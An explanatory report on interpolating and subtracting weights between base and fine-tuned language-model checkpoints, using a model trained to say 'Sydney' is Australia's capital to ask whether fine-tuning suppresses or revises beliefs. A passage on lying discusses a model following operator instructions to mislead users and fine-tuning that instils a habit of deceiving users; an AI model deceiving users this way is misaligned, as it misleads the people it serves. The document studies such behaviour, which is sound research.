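# Interpolating and subtracting weights between a language model's base and fine-tuned checkpoints, and what returning answers show

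## Checkpoints, fine-tuning and the difference between two sets of weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input into a prediction of what comes next, and training adjusts them. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific body of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and for narrower purposes such as changing what a model states about a single fact.

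Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so every weight in the new model has a counterpart in the old one. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones therefore gives a complete record of what fine-tuning changed. Without any further training, researchers have scaled this difference down, scaled it up, and subtracted it to see how the model's outputs change. If training replaced one of the model's answers, and the old answer returns as the weights move back towards their earlier values, the way it returns might show what training did to the old answer.

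### Checkpoints and base models

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one point in training. A checkpoint of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). Some developers publish the full series of checkpoints that led to a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a release of every stage and checkpoint along with the training data.

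*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes language models, uses the four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier member of that family. The first is the pretrained model, and the other three come after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, imitation of example answers), direct preference optimization (DPO, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, in that order. The order varies between developers. Apertus 1.5 8B, for example, went through reinforcement learning before DPO.

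Any of these checkpoints can be the starting point, and the choice determines which training stages the difference covers. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the final OLMo 2 weights gives the combined change from all three later stages, since the stage-by-stage differences add up to the total. Subtracting the DPO checkpoint instead gives only the change from reinforcement learning.

In this report, "base model" therefore means the checkpoint where the fine-tuning under study began, even if that checkpoint was already an assistant. Many authors keep the term for pretrained models, but the wider use is common too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained false claims into an assistant, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and called it the base model. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) write θ_base for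 a model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Undoing the fine-tuning in either experiment gives back an assistant rather than a raw text predictor.

Sometimes the earlier checkpoint is not public. For *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed pairs of models from before and after preference training. They found that the developers of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen had published the final checkpoints but not the SFT ones, so they used twelve models for which both were public.

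### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Full fine-tuning starts from the base weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them to make the next token of the training text more probable. Hu and colleagues write the result as Φ0 + ΔΦ, where Φ0 is the base weights and the change ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights.

Their own method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is much cheaper. It freezes an original weight matrix W0, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

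W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. With a rank r of 4, B is 12,288 by 4 and A is 4 by 12,288, so together they hold about 98,000 numbers. Their product BA is the same size as W0 but can change it in only four independent directions. Hu and colleagues found that even a rank of one or two can suffice. By adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices at rank 4, they cut the file saved for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins. After training, subtracting BA from the adapted weights recovers W0.

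### Logits, softmax and the choice of an answer

At each step a language model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The most probable token's logit is 1.15 higher than the second's, so it is e^1.15, or about 3.2, times as probable.

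A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick the runner-up in this example about one time in five. A setting called temperature divides all the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the leading token's probability rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453.

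The choice of decoder matters a good deal when the subject is an answer that changes. Take a model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Someone fine-tunes it to answer "Sydney". This is assertion-level fine-tuning, training a model to state a particular claim, and it may or may not change what else the model does with that claim. The convenient quantity to follow is the logit margin, the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the newly trained one:

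m = z(Canberra) − z(Sydney)

The comparison needs more care if the two names start with the same token or span several tokens, but the idea is the same. The margin is positive in the base model and negative after successful fine-tuning. Suppose two models in between have margins of −0.2 and +0.2. Under greedy decoding, this small difference completely reverses the answer. The first model always answers "Sydney" and the second always answers "Canberra", assuming no third answer is ahead of both. Under sampling at temperature 1, the share of "Canberra" rises only slightly, from 45 to 55 percent, counting just these two answers.

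Greedy decoding is also least reliable when the two answers are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the same prompt can yield different tokens at temperature zero depending on whether the hardware processes it alone or in a batch with others. The computer adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding in the last digit and can swap the ranking of two nearly equal scores. This affects the results much less if the experimenter records the logits rather than only the winning answer.

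### The task vector and the line through two checkpoints

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference between fine-tuned and original weights the name task vector. Writing θ0 for the base weights and θ1 for the fine-tuned ones,

τ = θ1 − θ0

where the subtraction runs element by element. Adding a multiple α of the task vector to the base weights gives a whole family of models on a straight line:

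θ(α) = θ0 + ατ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.58 after, its entry in τ is 0.08. At α = 0.5 the weight is 0.54. Using a value between 0 and 1 is partial reversion, because it moves the weights part of the way back to the base. At α = −1 the weight is 0.42. This is negation, which subtracts the change made by training from the base weight. At α = 1.5 the weight is 0.62, an extrapolation beyond the point where training stopped.

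This arithmetic is not guaranteed to produce a sensible model, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. Half of the weight change need not produce half of the change in behaviour. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple exception for image classifiers. If fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer, mixing the weights gives exactly the same result as mixing the two models' outputs. This equality does not hold when fine-tuning changes all the layers, and mixing networks that were trained separately from the start usually ruins them. Fine-tuned models mostly avoid this problem because they start from the checkpoint they are being mixed with. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important single condition for interpolation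 to work.

With a LoRA adapter, τ is BA in the matrices that the adapter covers and zero everywhere else. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) applies the formula in this form, testing finished LoRA updates at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without retraining. The aim was to limit the damage an update does to what the model already got right. A selection rule run on held-out data kept the full update for 17 of 24 checkpoints and chose a smaller multiple for the other seven. In an implementation, the coefficient has to multiply the product BA only once. At α = 0.5, scaling both B and A by one half would leave a quarter of the update instead of half.

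### Coefficients in the literature

Authors describe the same straight line but use different notation. Ilharco and colleagues call the multiplier of a task vector λ. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks, uses α for that multiplier and λ for mixing two models. Zheng and colleagues also use α, but they measure from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the values they tried, 0.1 to 0.5, are 1.1 to 1.5 when measured from the base.

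LoRA uses another α. Hu and colleagues multiply BA by a constant α/r, which they fix before training and which works much like a learning rate. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) changes that constant after training without changing B or A. This moves the model along the same line, and its position is the new value divided by the value used in training. An adapter trained with a LoRA alpha of 16 and run with 8 is halfway between the base and fine-tuned weights.

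From here on, α = 0 means the checkpoint before the fine-tuning under study, and α = 1 means the fine-tuned checkpoint. In the conversions below, the Ilharco rows apply when the model being edited is the base.

| Source | Formula in the source | Value of α here |
|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1 | α |
| Farn and colleagues | (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_t | λ |
| Ilharco and colleagues, addition | θ + λτ | λ |
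| Ilharco and colleagues, negation | θ + λ(−τ) | −λ |
| Zheng and colleagues | θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0) | 1 + α |
| *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* | W0 + (α/r)BA | LoRA alpha in use ÷ LoRA alpha in training |

Other formulas look the same but describe a different line. Song and Zheng write (1 − α)θ1 + αθ2 for a mixture of any two trained models, often two that were fine-tuned separately from one checkpoint. In that case neither end is the base, and lowering α to 0 gives the first fine-tuned model. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), the coefficient runs from an "Instruct" model at 0 to a "Thinking" model at 1, both descended from the same pretrained model. The Instruct model is a base in the sense used here only if the developers trained the Thinking model from it rather than directly from the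 pretrained model. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reverses the direction with αW1 + (1 − α)W2, so that α = 1 gives the first network.

### The old answer has to return

As we lower α from 1, starting with the model that answers "Sydney", we can ask at what value "Canberra" returns and whether a gradual or an abrupt return shows what fine-tuning did to the old answer. Fine-tuning may have suppressed that answer while leaving in place the structures that supported it. Or it may have caused belief revision, in which the new claim replaces the old one in the model's inferences and actions as well as its speech.

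The return of "Canberra" is not evidence either way, because at α = 0 the formula gives θ0, the weights of the base model, which answers "Canberra". *LARA* (2026) states the same property for a different kind of trained add-on, which adds corrections to the network's internal activations. Setting its coefficient to 0 restores the frozen base exactly. *LARA* presents this adjustable strength as something LoRA does not offer, but LoRA's strength was also adjusted in the experiments above. Under sampling, "Canberra" returns only as often as the base model gave it, which may be less than 100 percent of the time. If someone has merged an adapter into low-precision weights, subtracting it restores the base only up to rounding error.

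Suppose two models are fine-tuned from the same base. One learns to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, but still sends the visitor to Canberra when it plans a trip to the national parliament. The other sends the visitor to Sydney. Setting α to 0 for either model gives the same base weights, so no test at α = 0 can show which fine-tuned model was used.

In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the logits change continuously with the weights. (In mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some parts of the network, they can jump.) A margin that is positive at α = 0 and negative at α = 1 must therefore pass through zero somewhere in between, so a return point, written α*, exists whatever the fine-tuning did. Continuity doesn't determine where α* lies or how steeply the margin crosses zero. The margin might cross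 more than once, or a third city might be the top answer for some values of α. The destination given for a trip to parliament might change at the same α as the stated capital, or at quite a different one.

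## Suppression, belief revision and in-between belief

How fine-tuning affected the belief that Canberra is the capital depends on what it takes to have that belief. People who believe something also reason from it and act on it, so we need an account of belief that covers more than answers. If believing only meant answering "Canberra", a model that now answers "Sydney" would have lost the belief, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

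### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to do and experience certain things. A disposition is a tendency that an "if" sentence can describe, such as salt's tendency to dissolve if someone puts it in water. In Schwitzgebel's example, a person who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so in the right circumstances, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, conclude that there is beer in the house, and be surprised if the beer is gone. He calls this cluster the belief's dispositional stereotype. On his account, to have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough. Central dispositions count for more than marginal ones, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

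A missing disposition sometimes has an excuse. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may tell a guest that he has none while still believing that it is there. Schwitzgebel gives no strict rule for sorting excused from unexcused cases, but one consideration is how far the deviation spreads, and Joe deviates only with thirsty guests.

When dispositions are missing without an excuse, the question "does she believe it?" may have no accurate yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel (2001) introduced the term "in-between state of belief" for this in *In-Between Believing*. One of his later examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. It seems fair to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want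 to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. This differs from low confidence, because someone who is 60 percent sure of a claim hedges about it everywhere, while Ellen is quite sure of the rule in some situations and of its opposite in others.

Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences among the dispositions, which makes the account awkward to apply to language models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical study of whether AI systems can have beliefs and desires, separates "wide" dispositionalism, which includes such experiences, from "narrow" dispositionalism, which leaves them out. Schwitzgebel's own solution is a new word. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he defines belief* (with an asterisk) as belief without any commitment to consciousness. A language model has the belief* that P if it

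- consistently gives P, or something consistent with it, in reply to direct questions;
- frequently does the same when P bears on some other question;
- rarely denies P, its plain consequences, or knowledge of it;
- commonly combines P with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter to its output;
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable until it meets new evidence against P.

Below, a model's "belief" means belief*. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 failed these conditions for many claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, named both iron and cobalt in a single reply as the element two places to the right of manganese. But he found the models very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France, so a base model's belief about Canberra is a reasonable place to start.

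There is also evidence that a strong model's dispositions are consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they collected 16 outputs from each model, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put the outputs in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of their variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. None of the models had been trained to assert something false, so the results give a baseline for strong models without such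 training, in which what a model says about an uncertain matter is a good guide to what it will decide.

### The three states

Take the model that fine-tuning has taught to answer "Sydney".

The model has revised its belief if it now matches the stereotype for "Sydney is the capital" about as well as the base model matched the one for "Canberra is the capital". Such a model states the new claim, draws conclusions from it and acts on it, and no longer does so with the old one.

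Suppression has occurred if the model gives the new answer but the structures that supported the old one remain in the network and still guide other behaviour. These structures are whatever in the weights and the resulting activations made the base model answer "Canberra".

The model is in an in-between state of belief about the Sydney claim if it has only some of the dispositions typical of believing it and nothing excuses the absence of the others.

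These definitions overlap. Revision and in-between belief depend on what the model does across many situations, whereas suppression is partly a claim about its internals. A model with a suppressed belief will usually look in-between from the outside, because its answer fits one belief and its other behaviour fits another. But a model can also be in-between with little left to suppress. For example, training might damage the old structures and build only a weak new one, so that the model answers "Sydney" in English, "Melbourne" in French and nothing definite when planning a trip.

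### The representationalist objection

On Schwitzgebel's view, someone who has listed all of a person's dispositions has nothing further to find out about what she really believes. Representationalists disagree, holding that a belief is an internal representation that plays a certain role in thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue directly against Schwitzgebel in *Against dispositionalism*.

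They argue that a disposition to act produces an action only when some mental event triggers it, just as a fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. The best candidate for that event, they say, is the activation of a stored representation. They also cite an old card-sorting experiment in which people told to make a pile of spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer errors than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, though the correct pile was the same. If the belief about the task is a representation with parts, the extra negations explain the delay. A dispositionalist can report that one belief comes with slower sorting but has trouble explaining why.

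As for the in-between cases, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that beliefs sit in separate stores, which can contradict each other. A person can store a belief that some mental processes reach and others do not. On this view, the Sydney model would contain both claims, and would draw on one to answer questions and the other to plan trips.

Schwitzgebel replies that we care about beliefs because we care what people will do, feel and infer, and that any architecture with the same dispositions would do just as well. He compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion. Extraverts' brains make them extraverted, but being extraverted consists in the pattern of behaviour and feeling. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he adds that representationalists commit themselves to more about the architecture of the mind than anyone knows.

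I don't expect fine-tuning experiments to settle this dispute, but the definition of suppression above partly draws on the representationalist view. Two networks could behave identically in every test and still differ in whether the old structures survive. An experimenter can look for those structures inside a neural network, but not inside a person.

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated from two hidden variables, then trained them further on a decision that depended on only one of the variables. For the other variable, they measured whether a linear probe could still read it from the activations and whether changing it in the input still changed the decision. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of this information that bears on the next token was 0.98 times as readable as in the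 base network. The decision's response to the variable had fallen to 0.15 of its base level, though the same network's next-token predictions still responded to it. This comes close to suppression as defined here, in which the information stays and one output stops using it while another continues to.

The experiments also produced a case that fits neither suppression nor revision. In recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from token to token, fine-tuning left about half of one component readable, but the network almost entirely stopped using it for predictions (0.01 of the base level). Information can therefore remain readable while having almost no effect on predictions, so a successful probe for "Canberra" would not be enough to show suppression. These experiments also differ from the Sydney model in an important way, because their further training ignored the old information,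 whereas training a model to say "Sydney" pushes directly against the old answer.

### Lying, role-play, forgetting and ignorance

A model may answer "Sydney" for reasons that have nothing to do with suppression.

Suppose an operator's hidden instructions tell the base model to mislead users about the capital, and it complies. Like Joe, it believes that the capital is Canberra but has a reason for saying otherwise, and without the instructions it would say "Canberra". Fine-tuning could also train in a general habit of deceiving users, which would be harder to spot because a liar's old belief also survives and guides behaviour. But a liar uses the true answer to decide what to say. A model trying to deceive a visitor would have reason to send her to Sydney as well, or at least to keep the word "Canberra" out of her itinerary. A model whose old answer is merely suppressed has no such reason,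 so its plans should reveal that answer.

Role-play can look more like revision. A good model asked to continue a novel in which Sydney is the capital will put the parliament there and have the characters fly to Sydney to visit it. Assertion, inference and action all change together, but only inside the story. Schwitzgebel mentions an actor preparing a part as someone whose usual dispositions are temporarily masked. We can therefore test for role-play by leaving the fiction and asking the model which city is the capital. If fine-tuning has produced a "role" that no change of context ends, the dispositional account gives us no grounds for calling it a role.

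Forgetting is the partial or complete loss of the old answer. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting an old telephone number: at first he could recite it easily, later he needed a prompt, and eventually he might only recognize it in a list. A model that had completely forgotten that Canberra is the capital would not pick it out of a list of cities or send a visitor there to see parliament. It might answer "Sydney" because that is the most prominent Australian city remaining. Partial forgetting is harder to tell from suppression, since in both cases a hint can bring the answer back, but only a model that is suppressing the old answer uses it elsewhere without a hint. In the experiments by Li, Zheng and colleagues, real erasure was rare. It required 50,000 training steps with strong weight decay, which shrinks any weights that the training objective does not maintain, and it affected only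 information that neither the reward nor next-token prediction needed.

Plain ignorance is the easiest to rule out, because the base model answered "Canberra". Ignorance of a related fact is harder to rule out. A child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were, will not conclude that Europeans landed there. Similarly, a model may have thoroughly adopted "Sydney is the capital" and still send the visitor to Canberra because it does not connect parliaments with capitals. An experimenter should first check that the base model makes this connection.

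### What each state predicts

The table shows what to expect from each state. The new evidence in the third row is text in the prompt, such as an encyclopedia extract. Relearning means further training on the old answer.

| Test | Suppression | Belief revision | In-between belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions | "Sydney" for wordings like those in training; "Canberra" more often as the wording moves away from them | "Sydney" in any wording | The answer varies with the wording, perhaps with no simple pattern |
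| Inferences that depend on the claim | Still follow from "Canberra" | Follow from "Sydney" | Some follow from each, or from neither |
| New evidence for Canberra | A little restores the old answer; related behaviour hardly changes, as it never moved | The answer gives way only to good evidence, and related behaviour changes with it | Some answers give way much sooner than others |
| Relearning "Canberra" | Faster than learning an equally unfamiliar answer | No faster than learning such an answer | Fast for some kinds of question and slow for others |

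The row on inferences is the most informative because it directly checks whether the model still reasons from the old claim. Tests of implanted false facts rely heavily on questions of this kind.

Relearning speed is much weaker evidence. It has to be compared with something, such as how many training steps it takes to bring back "Canberra" and how many to install "Perth". Even then, a fully revised model may learn "Canberra" faster because it was trained on a lot of text about Canberra and government. Slow relearning doesn't prove that information was lost, either. Li, Zheng and colleagues froze their fine-tuned networks and trained a new output layer on a task that needed the neglected variable. The less that variable contributed to the variation in the activations, the more steps the new layer took. Once its contribution had fallen two-hundredfold, a network that still encoded the variable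 almost perfectly adapted no faster than an untrained one.

### Equal answers that respond differently to evidence

The row on new evidence assumes that two models can give the same answer but differ in how firmly they hold it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a coin of unknown bias to test this for beliefs set up by a prompt or by an intervention on activations.

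An ideal observer who starts with no opinion and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose two observers of a coin start from a prior worth one head and one tail. One who has seen one head in two tosses predicts heads with probability 0.5, and so does one who has seen 32 heads in 64. After sixteen more tosses with only four heads, the first observer's prediction drops to 6/20, or 0.30, and the second's only to 37/82, or about 0.45. Li, Wu and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief, and define the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth.

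They set up beliefs in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts showed a full record of tosses and others summarized it as counts. Others reported a probability from a source or told the model to assume one. In some of the models they also changed the activations directly. They then read the belief off as a prediction of the next toss in a sequence or as an explicit estimate, appended the same new tosses, usually sixteen, and read it again. To calculate the weight, they fitted

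p_after = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new. With m new tosses, the weight is w = m·a/S. For an ideal observer this comes out at exactly n, so 64 tosses should be worth 64 whether the prompt lists them or counts them.

Most of the models tested responded differently to new tosses depending on whether they had seen earlier tosses as a record or a summary, even when both had produced nearly the same estimate. The most direct comparison used six models and pairs of prompts, a record and a summary of 64 tosses, that produced estimates within 0.02 of each other. After the same sixteen new tosses, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record in four of the models. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the other. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike,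 and it stopped doing so when the question changed. Across all nine models, the 64 tosses carried the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Li, Wu and colleagues propose that the models keep no tally of evidence and work out each answer afresh from the text in their context. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts and then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or a record. Some proprietary models also did well. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

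The results for steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations, bear more closely on fine-tuning because no text in the prompt supports the belief they install. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a single addition gave the model the same prediction as a different record of tosses would have. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the effect, leaving at most 0.12 of it in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.24 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.42 and 0.43 for beliefs based on real records. An unrelated passage of the same length, about a town library, left the effect in place, so the evidence removed it, not the extra text. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept 0.40 of the installed content, more than the 0.29 it kept from a real record.

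Li, Wu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. They suggest training two models to the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other on the target probability itself, and comparing how quickly each changes its prediction when given contrary evidence. Until someone runs that experiment, it is hard to say which of their results apply to fine-tuning. When they added the vector at every position instead of once, it had a constant effect that evidence did not remove. Fine-tuned weights also apply at every token, so a model might keep answering "Sydney" even when shown an encyclopedia, while still planning trips as if the capital were Canberra. If a model readily drops the trained answer when given contrary evidence, that is a reason to suspect suppression, but keeping the answer is only weak evidence that the model has revised its belief.

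### Hard cases

The model that says "Sydney" but sends the visitor to Canberra resembles Ben, a driver in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Ben reads that his usual bridge is closed, but the next morning he drives towards it anyway. Philosophers have offered four verdicts on people like Ben. For the model, these would be that it believes what it says (Sydney), that it believes what it acts on (Canberra), that it switches between the two beliefs, or that it holds both at once. Schwitzgebel rejects all four and calls Ben's case in-between.

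Those who side with the professed belief tie belief to thoughtful, evidence-sensitive responses and attribute the rest to habit. For a fine-tuned model, this argument could instead support the belief implied by the itinerary, since "Sydney" may be a one-word reflex that training drilled in, while the itinerary comes out of many steps of reasoning. Schwitzgebel advises describing the dispositions in detail without answering the yes-or-no question. This seems right here, since we need that description to predict the model's behaviour.

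But the description has to cover more than a single trip. A model can consistently place Australia's capital in Sydney and its parliament in Canberra, just as the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam but its parliament sits in The Hague. A model that had revised only its belief about the capital would therefore plan the same trip as one with a suppressed answer. We could ask whether Australia's parliament sits in its capital. A "no" would fit a narrow but consistent revision, while a "yes" would contradict the model's other claims and make suppression more likely. It would also help to ask questions that depend on the word "capital" without mentioning parliament, such as which of two Australian cities is closer to the national capital.

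Another difficult case is a model that answers "Sydney" to "What is the capital of Australia?" but "Canberra" when it completes the sentence "The Australian capital, ...". Li, Wu and colleagues observed a similar split without any fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next coin toss, its prediction followed a record of 64 tosses fairly closely (a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect) but barely changed with a probability stated in the prompt (0.01). The model's explicit estimate of the probability followed the stated value and hardly followed the record (0.02). How firmly the model held to a stated probability also depended on the question. When the team asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, no amount of contrary evidence moved Llama from the stated probability. When they asked only about the next toss, the stated probability carried as much weight as 54 observed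 tosses.

For such a model, "it believes the capital is Sydney" is incomplete until we specify the form of question. Averaging over the forms would hide the difference between them. If the logit margin in favour of "Canberra" is −3 for the direct question and +3 for the sentence completion, the mean is zero, the same as for a model whose margin is zero on both forms. We need a separate margin for each form to distinguish the first model, which is in Ellen's condition, from the second, which is merely unsure.

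## Moving part of the way back to the base model

The logit margin at α = 0.5 is only useful if the mixed weights make a working language model. If they produced gibberish, the return of "Canberra" on the way back to the base would be weak evidence of what fine-tuning did to the old answer. Mixing weights usually works for a model and its own fine-tuned version, but not for two networks trained separately from the start.

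### Loss barriers

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

To check whether a straight line consists of working models, researchers compute the loss at points along it and look for a hump. *BUMP* (2026), a study of interpolation between neural networks, gives the usual definition of the loss barrier between two models θA and θB:

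barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θA + λθB) − ½(L(θA) + L(θB))

Here L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. The two models are linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero. A "mode" is a solution that training has reached. The definition comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

The formula assumes that both models have about the same loss, which is often false for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Suppose that on text calling Sydney the capital, the base model has a loss of 3 and the fine-tuned model a loss of 1, with a steady fall in between. The highest loss on the line is 3, at the base itself, and the average of the two ends is 2. The formula therefore gives a barrier of 1 where there is no hump at all. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing each point with a straight line drawn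 between the two losses. In the notation used here,

B(α) = L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)L(θ0) + αL(θ1)]

which is zero at both ends and, in this example, everywhere between them.

The result also depends on the text used to compute the loss. Loss on a large sample of encyclopedia articles can stay level along the whole line while the answer to one question about Australia changes, because a single answer hardly affects the average. Experimenters also can't test every value of α, so they take the maximum over a sample of points, which would miss a narrow hump between two of them. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), for example, measures the accuracy of image models at intervals of 0.1.

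### Why a shared starting point helps

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when the networks behave identically. For example, a very small network takes one number x and has two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is the first minus the second, which always equals x. Another network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its output is the second minus the first, which also equals x. But the weight into the first neuron is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so the average is 0. Every other weight also averages to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 whatever x is.

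Networks that start from different random weights generally don't put the same feature in the same neuron, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes linear connectivity as common when models share the early part of their training or when one has been rearranged to match the other. *BUMP* describes an experiment in which Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network's neurons to match another's, and the barrier between them disappeared. Transformers can also be rearranged in other ways that leave their outputs unchanged, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* applies several of these to independently trained language models.

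The neurons of a fine-tuned model don't need to be matched to those of its base in this way, because the model began as an exact copy. Each neuron is still in the same position and, unless training has changed its weights a lot, still has nearly the same function.

### From image models to language models

Wortsman and colleagues popularized interpolation between a base and a fine-tuned model with a method called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). They worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, improves its accuracy there but often makes it worse at recognizing the same objects in sketches or unusual photographs. In one earlier experiment, training only a final classifier raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2 to 85.4 percent but lowered average accuracy on five altered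 versions of the task from 73.3 to 71.8 percent.

WiSE-FT recovers much of the lost robustness by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back toward the base model. On six further tests, including satellite images, wildlife camera images and video frames, the model at α = 0.5 was 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points more accurate on the altered data than the fine-tuned model, and it lost at most 0.3 points on the original task. Wortsman and colleagues recommended α = 0.5 for anyone who doesn't know which value suits the task.

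A year later, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) tried this with text in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then interpolated between the two copies. The base model is not on the line between them. At each point they generated text and measured its perplexity with a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Moving from the negative copy to the positive one, perplexity stayed stable while the text became steadily more positive. After the words "The movie was", the probabilities of favourable words rose and those of unfavourable words fell throughout.

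They then interpolated between two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining: DistilGPT-2, a small version of GPT-2, and a model they had trained from scratch on web text. Every intermediate model failed at basic language modelling. Some of these failures did not show up in perplexity, which was sometimes lower for intermediate models than for either original model. Those intermediate models produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. A separate grammar score was high only for the two original models.

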